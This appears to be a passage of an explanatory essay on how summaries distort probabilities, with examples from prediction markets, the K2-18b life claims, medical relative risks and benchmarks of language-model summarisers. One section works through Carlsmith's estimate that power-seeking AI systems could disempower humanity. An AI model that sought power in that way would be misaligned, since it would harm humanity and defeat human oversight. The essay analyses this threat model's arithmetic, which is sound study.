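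"The study looked for X" implies even less, since it leaves out the result. Similarly, a doctor who orders a scan to "rule out" a blood clot hasn't diagnosed one. The equation for the aliens market also applies to test results, with a positive test in place of a confirmation. If 1% of people have an infection, and a test catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, about 6% of people will test positive (0.9% correctly and 4.95% wrongly). A summary that reports 6% as infected gives a rate about six times too high.

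### Verbs that take a claim for granted

A *factive* verb commits the writer to the truth of what follows it. "Discovered", "revealed" and "knows" usually work this way, while "said", "claimed" and "believes" do not. The commitment often remains when the sentence is negated. For example, "the agency did not reveal that the dam was cracked" still implies that the dam was cracked. So an editor who changes "stated" to "revealed" adds the claim that the statement is true, even if every number and hedge stays the same.

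A factive verb in a forecast can make readers think the claim that follows it is true, even when the stated probability is low. "There is a 14% chance that the US will reveal that aliens exist" sounds as though aliens exist and only the announcement is in doubt. "Confirm" doesn't always have this effect, since "the lab did not confirm that the sample was contaminated" leaves open whether it was. But "Will the US confirm that aliens exist?" can still be read as assuming that they do. The exchanges avoid this reading by using "states" in their rules.

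News copy has the problem too. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Trump vows to release classified information on aliens* that Trump had accused Obama of "confirming aliens exist". By then Obama had explained that he had seen no evidence of alien contact.

Readers tend to take a reported claim as true even without a factive verb. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ross and Pavlick with 137 verbs, in which both people and an early language model tended to make this inference. The paper's own experiment changed "learned" to "someone said" and kept the rest of the information the same. Models then adjusted their probabilities for a related hypothesis less, and more often in the wrong direction. So a summariser who swaps these verbs can change what another model concludes from the summary.

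A program also cannot settle the matter with a list of verbs. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) gives the example "I knew I was going to die out there", said by someone who survived.

### The swap in headlines and AI summaries

In October 2025, Polymarket traders gave a 6% chance that the US would confirm extraterrestrial life that year, and a 5% chance that Bitcoin would reach $200,000. Benzinga reported the odds under the headline *Aliens Are More Likely Than $200,000 Bitcoin In 2025, Polymarket Odds Say* (2025). The article gave the confirmation odds correctly, then restated them as the plausibility of "an alien sighting". The same 6% was thus applied to a confirmation, a sighting, and aliens themselves.

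The headline of IBTimes UK's *UFO Skeptic Made $1,000 Standing Bet That Disclosure Will Never Happen* (2026) similarly omits the terms of a bet by the UFO sceptic Michael Shermer. He bet that NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society will not confirm extraterrestrial intelligence by 31 December 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026). Someone who thinks the galaxy is full of intelligent life, all of it very far away, could sensibly make that bet.

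In the closest documented AI case, which involves no probability, Apple's AI feature for summarising phone notifications condensed a *New York Times* report into "Netanyahu arrested" in November 2024. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* describes the notification from a journalist's screenshot, which the BBC could not verify. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 861*, Apple reportedly switched the summaries off on 16 January 2025. Gadget Hacks reports that Apple later brought them back with a warning in red text.

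Nobody seems to have counted how often AI summaries turn the chance that something will be confirmed into the chance that it exists. The aliens market therefore only shows how the mistake works.

### Invented news beside the odds

Polymarket also publishes AI-written news timelines next to some of its prices. These fail in a different way, because some entries contain made-up information. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded over 65,000 timeline entries from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that 353 of the web addresses cited as Associated Press stories were not real, which the agency confirmed. One entry falsely reported that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028. Another attributed a 40% fall in her market price to a campaign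 fundraising shortfall, and also cited a story that didn't exist. The Tow Center did not give an error rate for all the entries.

Most of these failures are plain hallucination, but one entry is closer to proposition drift. On 23 May 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the US and Iran were "edging closer" to an agreement, and that Trump put the odds at 50/50. Polymarket's timeline said the newspaper had reported a deal, though there was none. The entry linked to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian network, and matched the page there, which had already turned the cautious report into a finished agreement.

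## When a conditional claim loses its condition

Many forecasts are conditional. For example, hydrologists might forecast a 70% chance of a flood if emissions stay high, and a summary might report only "a 70% chance of a flood". How misleading that is depends on how likely emissions are to stay high and how likely a flood is if they don't. The hydrologists may not have published either figure.

### The size of the error

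The equation for the aliens market works for any event A and condition B. It averages the chance of A when B is true and when B is false, weighted by how likely B is:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that emissions stay high, and the chance of a flood is 70% if they do and 20% if they fall. The overall chance of a flood is then 70% × 40% + 20% × 60%, or 28% + 12% = 40%. The summary's figure of 70% is 30 points too high.

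Rearranging the equation gives the error directly:

P(A|B) − P(A) = P(not B) × (P(A|B) − P(A|not B))

Cutting a condition from a claim causes a large error if the condition may well fail and makes a big difference to the event's probability, but almost no error if the condition is almost sure to hold or barely affects that probability.

Dropping a condition can also make a risk seem too small. Suppose engineers put the chance of a flood at 5% if a new barrier is ready in time and 45% if it isn't, with even odds of finishing it. The overall chance is 25%, but a summary that drops the condition might give only "a 5% chance of a flood", which is a fifth of that. The same can happen to any reassurance that depends on a safeguard, such as an AI developer's statement that a model is low-risk as long as its monitoring works.

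### Carlsmith's six steps

The first term of the equation, P(A|B) × P(B), is the chance that B and A both happen. Forecasters can extend it to a longer chain of events by multiplying by the chance of each new step, given all the steps before it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

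| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
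| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022, he added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate steps.

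Suppose a summary says, "Carlsmith puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95%." That number is in the report, but it is more than 18 times Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of that chance. The 95% applies only if AI systems have already disempowered nearly everyone. It is largely a judgement about value, because some people think those systems might go on to create a good future. Quoting step 5 alone is an easier mistake, because "a 40% chance that AI will disempower humanity" sounds like a complete forecast. Carlsmith's overall figure for that event was 5.4%.

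In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith reworded the argument in positive terms, which implied about a 95% chance of *avoiding* this kind of catastrophe. An editor who searched the report only for "95%" would find the number whether the summary predicted disaster or safety, so the search would not show whether the summary was accurate.

The appendix also has a three-step version, in which the step about difficulty has a 35% chance instead of 40%. Carlsmith explains that the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them fewer flawed systems would look attractive enough to deploy. By the first equation, if the chance is 40% with strong incentives, and those incentives are 80% likely, the chance without them must be about 15%, because 40% × 80% + 15% × 20% = 35%.

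A summariser can also go wrong by adding a condition. "If we build such systems, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe" misstates the report, because the 5% already accounts for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build them by 2070. Assuming step 1 raises the product to about 8%, and assuming steps 1 and 2 raises it to about 10%.

Some critics distrust long chains like this one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith cites, calls the problem the "multiple stage fallacy". Forecasters may fail to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have happened, and so give the later steps too low a probability. In effect, they drop the condition before anyone summarises the forecast. Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the product, because people rarely give any single step a probability near 100%. Carlsmith accepts these concerns but points out that an argument with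 few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

Carlsmith also varied the inputs, and the result ranged from about 1% with low estimates to about 40% with high ones. So the 5% is a loose personal estimate, but even 40% is far below 95%.

### Swapping the two halves of a conditional

A summary can keep both parts of a conditional probability but change the claim by reversing them. For the infection test in the previous section, the chance of a positive result given infection is 90%. The chance of infection given a positive result is only about 15%, because about 5.85% of people test positive and 0.9% are both positive and infected.

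The same reversal often happens with statistical significance. Researchers who test for an effect commonly calculate a *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if there is no effect. Physicists and astronomers often restate it in *sigmas*, which measure how far a result is from what they would expect if there were no effect. Three sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3%.

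A three-sigma result means P(data this extreme | no effect) = 0.3%. P(no effect | data) also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand and how well it would explain the data. Readers often confuse the two, subtract 0.3% from 100%, and wrongly conclude that the effect is 99.7% certain.

### Three sigma on K2-18b

In April 2025, newspapers and websites reported that a distant planet had a 99.7% chance of harbouring life. The story came from a study of K2-18b, which orbits a star 124 light years away. When the planet passes in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths of starlight. *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) used observations from the James Webb Space Telescope and reported three-sigma evidence for dimethyl sulfide (DMS), dimethyl disulfide (DMDS) or both. On Earth, according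 to a University of Cambridge press release, only living things produce these gases.

The three sigma came from comparing two models, not from an ordinary p-value. Madhusudhan and colleagues fitted the data with a model atmosphere that contained the two gases, and again with the same model without them. They then calculated how many times more probable the data were under the first model, a ratio known as a *Bayes factor*. It was about 45 in their main analysis, and they converted it to 3.2 sigma.

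To turn the Bayes factor of 45 into a probability that the gases are there, a reader needs a probability from before the observation. The reader converts that probability to odds and multiplies them by 45. This calculation assumes that one of the two models is right.

| Chance of the gases before the data | Chance after the data |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |

To reach 99.7%, a reader would have to be about 88% sure that the gases were there before the telescope looked.

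#### How the number moved from the data to aliens

The press release explained three sigma as "a 0.3% probability that they occurred by chance", where "they" meant the observations. Readers can easily take this as the chance that the result is a fluke, which swaps the conditional. The New World made the swap explicit by reporting that the researchers saw only a 0.3% chance that their interpretation was wrong.

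Other writers subtracted the 0.3% from 100%. Varsity's *Cambridge researchers find ‘strongest evidence yet’ of life on distant exoplanet* gave "approximately a 99.7% certainty" for the presence of DMS. This treated the probability of the data given a hypothesis as the probability of the hypothesis given the data. It also left out DMDS, although the two gases were barely distinguishable in the telescope data. When Madhusudhan and colleagues put both in the model, the evidence for including DMS was only one sigma.

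Ghosh's BBC report, *Scientists find 'strongest evidence yet' of life on distant planet*, called the evidence "new but tentative". An apparent reprint on MyJoyOnline equated three sigma with 99.7% and an earlier one-sigma result with 68%. The problem is easier to see with the 68% figure. Noise alone produces a result of one sigma or more about a third of the time, so such a result hardly makes it 68% likely that a gas is there.

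News articles then applied the number to life instead of the gas. On the morning of 17 April, Vij (2025) wrote in LADbible's *James Webb Space Telescope discovers ‘best ever signs of life’* that astronomers were "99.7 percent" certain they had found the best sign yet of alien life. That evening, a subheading in Nair's (2025) *Everything we know about alien planet discovered by James Webb Telescope*, on the same site, called the planet "'99.7 percent' likely to have biological life on its surface". GB News put the claim in a headline, *‘99.7% chance of alien life’, top scientist declares*. These articles didn't necessarily copy one another, but they show several stages of the change.

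Specialist outlets made this error too. Science Media Centre Spain's headline, *Study finds three sigma probability of biological activity outside our solar system* (2025), kept the term "three sigma" but applied it to biological activity. The same page quoted the astrophysicist David Clements, who said the study was not yet a clear detection of the gases.

Even certainty about the gases would not make life certain. Catherine Heymans, Scotland's Astronomer Royal, told the BBC that a five-sigma result would still leave open where the gas came from. According to the press release, an unknown chemical process could be the source. In the first equation, P(life) depends on P(life | gases) as well as P(gases). If the gases had an 80% chance of being present, and life had a 50% chance of existing if they were, the case with both would contribute 40 percentage points to the chance of life. The true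 probabilities could be far lower, but the headlines treated both as nearly 100%.

#### What other astronomers found

The three-sigma figure also depended on which other gases the model allowed. The main model had four, including methane and carbon dioxide, which earlier observations had detected. When Madhusudhan and colleagues tried a model with 20 gases, the evidence for DMS or DMDS fell to two sigma. *Are there Spectral Features in the MIRI/LRS Transmission Spectrum of K2-18b?* (2025) cited this dependence as a reason to ask whether the data contained any real features.

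*Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and Radica, 2025) combined data from three of the telescope's instruments and found no statistically significant evidence for either gas. It estimated that astronomers would need to watch the planet cross its star about 25 more times to distinguish the supposed features from a flat line at three sigma. The April result came from a single crossing. Astronomy's *New study revisits signs of life on K2-18 b* reports that in July 2025 a NASA-led team also found no conclusive evidence of DMS.

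In August, *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) attributed the signal to instrument noise. The outcome depended on how astronomers grouped neighbouring wavelengths. The original grouping favoured the gases, but 87.5% of the analyses with the new paper's preferred grouping did not. The result had been stable in Madhusudhan and colleagues' own checks, which used several groupings and noise treatments and gave between 2.9 and 3.4 sigma each time.

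This matters for the 0.3% because a significance level is only as accurate as the model of what the data would look like with no effect. If the instrument produces patterns of noise that the model leaves out, data this extreme will occur by chance more often than the model predicts.

These studies found the evidence for the gases too weak, but they did not show that the gases are absent. The 87.5% is a share of analyses, but a summary could easily misquote it as "an 87.5% chance that K2-18b has no DMS," which would repeat the original mistake in the other direction.

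### Early evidence from GPT-4 summaries

Few researchers have measured how well language models keep conditions when they summarise. An early attempt came from Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*. They had GPT-4 shorten 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog, each 600 to 700 words long, to 200 words or fewer. They then compared five kinds of uncertain wording in the articles and the summaries:

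- *Epistemic* wording marks a lack of knowledge ("It may be raining").
- *Dynamic* wording includes necessity ("I have to go").
- *Doxastic* wording reports a belief ("He believes that the Earth is flat").
- *Investigation* wording describes what someone looked into ("We examined the role of" a protein).
- *Condition* wording makes one thing depend on another ("If it rains, we'll stay in").

For each uncertain expression in a summary, a program found the most similar passage in the article and checked whether that passage had the same kind of uncertainty. *Precision* is the share of uncertain expressions in the summaries that had a match. *Recall* compares the number of matches with the number of uncertain expressions in those passages.

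Condition expressions scored poorly, with a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.33, compared with 0.67 and 0.49 for all five kinds together. Investigation wording scored highest, at 0.81 and 0.59. But the summaries contained only 35 condition expressions, 12 of which had a match, so chance could plausibly explain the gap in recall, though probably not the gap in precision.

Of the two scores, recall reflects lost conditions, and some loss is normal in a text a quarter as long as the original. Low precision means that most of the conditions in the summaries had no counterpart in the matched passage. GPT-4 may have added them, the program may have picked the wrong passage, or the labels may have been wrong.

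Some of the labels may well be wrong, because GPT-4 also did the labelling. Two linguists checked its annotations on 15 articles and found only 58.8% correct. After the researchers gave it the corrections as examples, the linguists found 80.4% correct on two other articles. The study is better evidence that conditions are hard to track than that GPT-4 drops two-thirds of them.

### KEEP-Bench

*KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was a later, larger and more direct test. It studied context compression, in which a model shortens documents or an AI agent's records so that another model can use them with less computation. Of its 4,102 test cases, 1,364 are about conditions.

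The researchers built each case from an existing question that takes two to four facts to answer. They replaced the real names with invented ones so that a model could not fill a gap from memory. They then rewrote one fact to hold only under a stated condition, and added a separate paragraph explaining that things could differ without that condition. Finally, they mixed the relevant paragraphs with irrelevant ones, for an average of 21 paragraphs per case.

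One question is how many wildlife species live where a plant called thornvine grows. According to the documents, thornvine grows in the Virellian Highlands, and an investigator's survey in the last century put the number of species there at 45,000. Other surveys and periods have different figures, so a summary that says only that the Highlands have 45,000 species loses the condition that the figure comes from that survey and period.

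The researchers scored the summaries on two measures. *Condition recall* is the share of cases in which the summary keeps the condition attached to the fact that needs it. *All-proposition recall* is the share in which it keeps that condition and every other fact needed for the answer. GPT-5.2 graded the summaries and agreed with human checkers on 91 of 100 decisions from the condition cases.

| Model | Condition kept | Condition and all facts kept |
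|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.2% | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 65.8% | 54.5% |
| BRIEF-Pro | 61.6% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.1% | 37.0% |
| EXIT | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 0.1% |

BRIEF-Pro and EXIT are programs built to compress text. The others are general language models. Their prompts said that the answer might depend on a condition, told them not to leave it out, and included worked examples of good summaries. GPT-5.4 mini still left out the condition about half the time.

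The best model, Gemma 4 31B, kept the condition in 85.2% of cases when it was given the worked examples along with instructions to preserve conditions. With the same instructions but no examples, it kept the condition in 61.5% of cases.

The length limit also affected recall. The normal limit was two sentences for each fact in the chain, or four sentences for the thornvine question. Doubling it raised all-proposition recall from 71.2% to 85.9% for Gemma 4 31B and from 37.0% to 52.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Halving the normal limit lowered recall to 47.5% and 23.8%, respectively. The summaries were about a twentieth of the original length or less, so ordinary summaries with more room may lose fewer conditions, but ordinary users are also less likely to ask for conditions or supply examples.

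Condition recall penalizes omissions as well as proposition drift. A summary fails if it reports 45,000 species without mentioning the survey, but it also fails if it leaves out the species count. Only the first failure attaches the figure to a wider claim, so drift in GPT-5.4 mini's summaries could be much rarer than the 50% failure rate.

The benchmark also counts more things as conditions than the "if" in a forecast. In the thornvine case, the condition is a source and a date, and nobody has to estimate the chance that it holds. The scores don't measure how often a model would turn "a 70% chance if emissions stay high" into "a 70% chance". Man and colleagues tested only two commercial models, both from their developers' smaller and cheaper ranges, so the strongest models may do better.

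## When a relative risk is read as an absolute one

A relative risk depends on its baseline much as a conditional forecast depends on its condition. "The drug halves the risk of a heart attack" could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%. A summary that omits the baseline leaves readers to guess it, and one that presents the relative figure as a person's actual chance makes a different claim.

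### The arithmetic

Two formulas connect relative and absolute risks:

new risk = relative risk × baseline risk

absolute difference = new risk − baseline risk

*Perioperative oxygen therapy* (Elfeky, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on giving patients oxygen around the time of surgery, uses the example of a relative risk of 0.82, an 18% reduction. If 40 in every 1,000 patients would otherwise get an infection at the site of the operation, the reduction brings that to 32.8 (0.82 × 40), or about 7 fewer infections. If the baseline is 400 in 1,000, it brings that to 328, or 72 fewer. The reviewers counted a difference of 10 per 1,000 as small and 50 per 1,000 as large, so the same 18% reduction is trivial at the first baseline and large at the second.

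Their results show how relative figures can distort a comparison between benefits and harms. The table compares patients who received 80% oxygen with those who received 30–35%.

| Outcome | Relative change | Absolute change per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Infection at the site of the operation | 13% lower | 16 fewer |
| Death | 17% higher | 3 more |
| Collapse of part of a lung | 47% higher | 65 more |

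The relative change is larger for deaths than for infections, but the absolute change is about five times as large for infections because infections are much more common. Dividing the absolute change by the relative change gives baselines of about 120 infections and 18 deaths per 1,000. The evidence for both effects is weak, and the confidence intervals are consistent with no effect.

A relative risk can stay the same while the benefit to patients varies widely. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) describes a blood pressure treatment that multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6. Strokes fell from 15 to 9 per 1,000 among patients at mild risk, and from 200 to 120 per 1,000 among those at moderate risk. Doctors would have to treat 167 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, but only 13 in the second. This measure, the *number needed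 to treat*, is 1 divided by the absolute difference in risk.

The relative risk happened to be the same in both groups, but it can differ. Anyone who applies a study's relative risk to people with a different baseline risk assumes that it stays constant. That is sometimes impossible, since tripling a 40% risk would give 120%.

The relative figure also depends on whether the writer counts the people who have a stroke or the people who don't. In the moderate-risk group, the share without a stroke rose from 80% to 88%, a 10% relative increase, so "40% fewer strokes" and "10% more people without a stroke" describe the same result. A summariser who rewrites the first as "patients were 40% more likely to avoid a stroke" makes a false claim, because the 40% is the reduction in strokes.

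### Per cent and percentage points

A *percentage point* is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If a 10% risk rises by 50%, it becomes 15%, because half of 10 is 5. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) warn in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* that readers may instead add 50 percentage points and get 60%.

In a 1993 study by Malenka and colleagues, patients saw both the baseline risk and the relative change, but only 28% correctly identified the absolute benefit of a medicine. So a summary that includes the baseline but leaves readers to calculate the absolute change may still mislead many of them.

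The format can also change decisions. In the same study, 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they saw its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% would when they saw it in absolute terms. In a 2011 trial by Perneger and Agoritsas, 94% of doctors judged a new drug effective after reading about a relative reduction in deaths, but only 68% did after reading the same result as a 2-percentage-point drop in mortality. One company advertised a heart drug as reducing deaths from heart attacks by 42% and gave the absolute fall, from 8.5% to 5%, in the small print.

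A summariser often can't restore the baseline because the source doesn't give it. Farmer and colleagues cite a 2002 analysis of press releases from medical journals, which found that only 55% of the releases comparing two groups gave base rates.

Relative figures still have uses. The chance of dying on any one car journey is tiny, but wearing a seatbelt is so easy that a relative figure may be a reasonable way to persuade people to wear one. Absolute numbers can also sound more alarming than percentages. Farmer and colleagues note that a journalist could report the same rise in unemployment as 0.1% or 18,000 people.

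### The BBC experiment

A reader who knows roughly how common a condition is could fill in a missing baseline. Farmer and colleagues tested this in March 2019 with a BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking. The BBC's website randomly showed readers one of two versions. The relative version reported that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chances of the condition by 50%, compared with eating fewer than one. The absolute version gave the chances as roughly 9 in 100 for people eating more than two portions and 19 in 100 for those eating fewer than one.

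The analysis included 1,093 people who completed a survey linked at the end of the story. The table compares 189 readers of the relative version, who estimated the two absolute risks, with 313 readers of the absolute version, who tried to remember them.

| | Risk with few mushrooms | Risk with more mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in the absolute version | 19 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
| Median estimate, relative version | 17 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
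| Median error, relative version | 11 points | 6 points |
| Median error, absolute version | 0 points | 0 points |
| Mean error, relative version | 16.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Mean error, absolute version | 5.6 points | 3.5 points |

The median estimates were close to the truth, but 97% of people gave wrong estimates. Farmer and colleagues think this was probably a "wisdom of the crowd" effect, in which guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. This cancelling does little to help an individual reader, who makes only one guess. Thirty of the 189 people gave estimates in which eating more mushrooms raised the risk. The other answers clustered around a halving of the risk, so many people probably understood the 50% reduction but started from the wrong baseline.

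Part of the difference in errors arises because remembering a number is easier than working one out. But ordinary readers of the two stories would face the same difference in difficulty.

Readers did not rate the absolute version of the story as less interesting or harder to understand than the relative version. Readers of the relative version rated their understanding lower if they had first tried to estimate the absolute risks, perhaps because trying made them notice what they didn't know.

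Readers chose whether to take the survey. Those who did were 52 on average, and four in five had a degree. Some browsers could show only the absolute version, so the assignment was not perfectly random. The experiment covered only one story, about a reduction in the risk of a fairly common condition. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the median would be as accurate for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people.

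### Which people the percentage counts

Even an absolute risk can mislead a reader who doesn't know its reference class. In the rain survey described earlier, people knew the figure was 30%, but many misunderstood what it was 30% of. Medical averages can cause a similar problem. Colnet and colleagues give a number needed to treat of 22 for the two groups of blood pressure patients combined. A patient at mild risk who read only that figure would greatly overestimate the benefit, because the number for mild-risk patients is 167.

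The mushroom story's absolute figures have the same weakness. They came from a *cross-sectional* study in Singapore, which examined people at a single point in time. The 19 in 100 was therefore the share of one group of participants who had the condition, but a British reader could easily mistake it for their own chance of developing it. Both versions of the story also said that mushrooms "lowered" the chances, although such a study can't establish cause and effect. Adding the baseline corrects only one of these problems.

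Writing a risk as a number of people, such as "9 out of 100 people who ate mushrooms", encourages the writer to say who those people are. Schneider and colleagues advise using the same total throughout. Readers who compare "1 in 500" with "1 in 700" may think the second risk is higher because 700 is the bigger number. People also tend to see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". A summariser who replaces one with the other states the same risk but may change how worried readers feel.

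### Processed meat and the meaning of "Group 1"

In October 2015, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified processed meat as "carcinogenic to humans". This put it in Group 1, along with tobacco and asbestos. Red meat went into Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans".

IARC's groups rank how strong the evidence is that something is a cancer *hazard*, meaning that it can cause cancer. They do not measure how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure, as WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains. Group 1 means that IARC considers the evidence convincing that P(cancer | exposure) is higher than P(cancer | no exposure), whether the difference is large or small.

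Newspapers treated the ranking as a measure of danger. Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015) quotes the *Daily Mail* as reporting that bacon, burgers and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes". The *Guardian* put processed meat "among most carcinogenic substances". Even a cancer charity, Australia's Cancer Council, described the evaluation in *Not everything gives you cancer* (2015) as being about "how likely" the meats were to cause cancer.

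IARC (2015) also estimated the size of the risk. On the day of the announcement, it said that eating about 50 grams of processed meat a day raised the risk by a little under 20%, and called this "a small risk". Cancer Council gave the figure as 18% for bowel cancer.

A reader needs a baseline to see what 18% means. Cancer Research UK's *Bacon, ham, hot dogs, salami* (2024) describes a study in which 45 of every 10,000 people who ate less than 11 grams of red and processed meat a day were diagnosed with bowel cancer. The next table applies three readings of "18%" to that baseline.

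| Reading | Cases per 10,000 | Extra cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 18% higher | 53 | 8 |
| The risk is 18 percentage points higher | 1,845 | 1,800 |
| The risk is 18% | 1,800 | 1,755 |

Only the first reading is correct, and the other two overstate the extra cases more than 200-fold. The calculation is only an illustration, because the 18% and the 45 come from different research. The baseline also covers only the period of the study, so lifetime risk would be higher. The study's own estimate was 14 extra cases per 10,000 among people who ate 79 grams of red and processed meat a day, a relative increase of about 31%.

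People disagree about who was to blame for the confusion. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, attribute the alarm largely to a failure to explain clearly how hazard differs from risk, and use the case to show that expert institutions can communicate badly. A scientist who coordinated one of IARC's working groups defended the agency in *Some clarifications on red meat and cancer*, published by Science in the net. The scientist wrote that the press release contained all the information, but that journalists "do not always read releases from top to bottom". The *Daily Mail* published its claim four days before the announcement, so the wording of the release can't explain that report.

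### Tests of language models

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often language models leave out baseline risks, or present relative risks as absolute ones, when they summarise medical research. Several studies have compared models' summaries with people's, but they scored broader qualities.

Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, looked at 18 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Two assessors judged that ChatGPT summarised the results sufficiently in 94% of assessments, compared with 61% for the published human summaries. The model had a detailed prompt based on Cochrane's guidance, which the human writers may not have followed. The assessors' checklist had no separate item for baselines or absolute risks, so the model's advantage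 might not extend to them.

In *Large language model versus clinician written summaries of research papers*, Guthmann, Martin and colleagues (2026) also found that a model did well. Microsoft Copilot's summaries contained errors for 2 of 24 papers, while clinicians' summaries contained errors for 9. These totals don't show how often Copilot or the clinicians left out an absolute risk.

In *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), three models wrote 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One person scored 51 of them by hand, and they averaged 2.29 out of 3 for numerical accuracy. That score covered effect sizes, percentages and p-values, and a separate score covered side effects and other safety concerns. No category covered baselines or whether a risk was relative or absolute. A summary could correctly repeat a relative risk, omit the baseline, and still get full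 marks for numerical accuracy.

The closest test used answers to health questions instead of summaries. For *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat about screening for breast and prostate cancer. The scoring criteria included whether the answers gave numbers for benefits and harms and whether they said what group a probability referred to. The researchers varied how well informed the prompts were, from the simplest, which asked about the "advantage" of screening, to the most informed, which asked for its absolute effect.

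Better questions produced much better answers, but even with the most informed prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the points. Le Chat did somewhat better. When 300 members of the public wrote their own questions, those who had no advice on prompting got answers that earned only 13% or 17% of the points, depending on the scoring system. Scores rose moderately when people were given a short reminder to ask about options, advantages, risks and how likely these were.

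These results suggest that users who want absolute risks should ask for them. They don't show how often models leave out a baseline that a source states, because the models had no source text to summarise and the researchers reported only total scores. The public's questions were also often too broad for the answers to earn full marks. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

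Researchers have also tested whether models, like doctors and patients, respond to how a risk is worded. These tests compared gains with losses, such as a 90% chance of survival with a 10% chance of death, rather than relative with absolute risks. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), this rewording changed the type of recommendation in 22% of cases for the most consistent of seven models and 63% for the least consistent. It rarely reversed the models' advice and more often changed whether they made a definite recommendation.

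Extra information doesn't reliably solve this. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble after reading up to four additional facts. The wording still swayed the choice in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and number of facts tested. It had little effect in two, and the results were unclear in the other six. None of the six models was a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before answering. The paper cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

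## From the people studied to everyone

A trial's percentage, like the 19 in 100 in the mushroom story, describes the people the researchers counted. A summary can leave out those people with a few small edits. Suppose a report says, "In this trial, 60% of patients improved."

1. "Patients in this trial improved." This drops the quantifier, and with it the 40% who didn't improve.
2. "Patients improve on this drug." This drops the past tense and the trial, so a report of what happened once becomes a statement about what generally happens.
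3. "The drug works." This drops the patients. It also credits the drug with the improvement, though some patients might have got better anyway.

The edits matter most to readers who differ from the people in the trial. Suppose 75% of patients under 65 improve on the drug, but only 30% of older patients do. If two-thirds of the trial's patients were under 65, the share of all patients who improve is 75% × 2/3 + 30% × 1/3 = 60%. In a clinic where four in five patients are 65 or older, that share would be 75% × 1/5 + 30% × 4/5 = 39%. A doctor there who reads only that the drug works can't tell that the trial's result needs adjusting.

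"The drug works" is a *generic*, a statement about a whole category that doesn't specify how many members it covers. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children, and one child who hates sweets doesn't refute it. Because it is unclear what a generic rules out, it is hard to check one by looking for a situation that the source permits and the summary rules out.

### Three kinds of broader claim

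The main study of this change in AI summaries comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They looked for three kinds of generalisation in statements of results:

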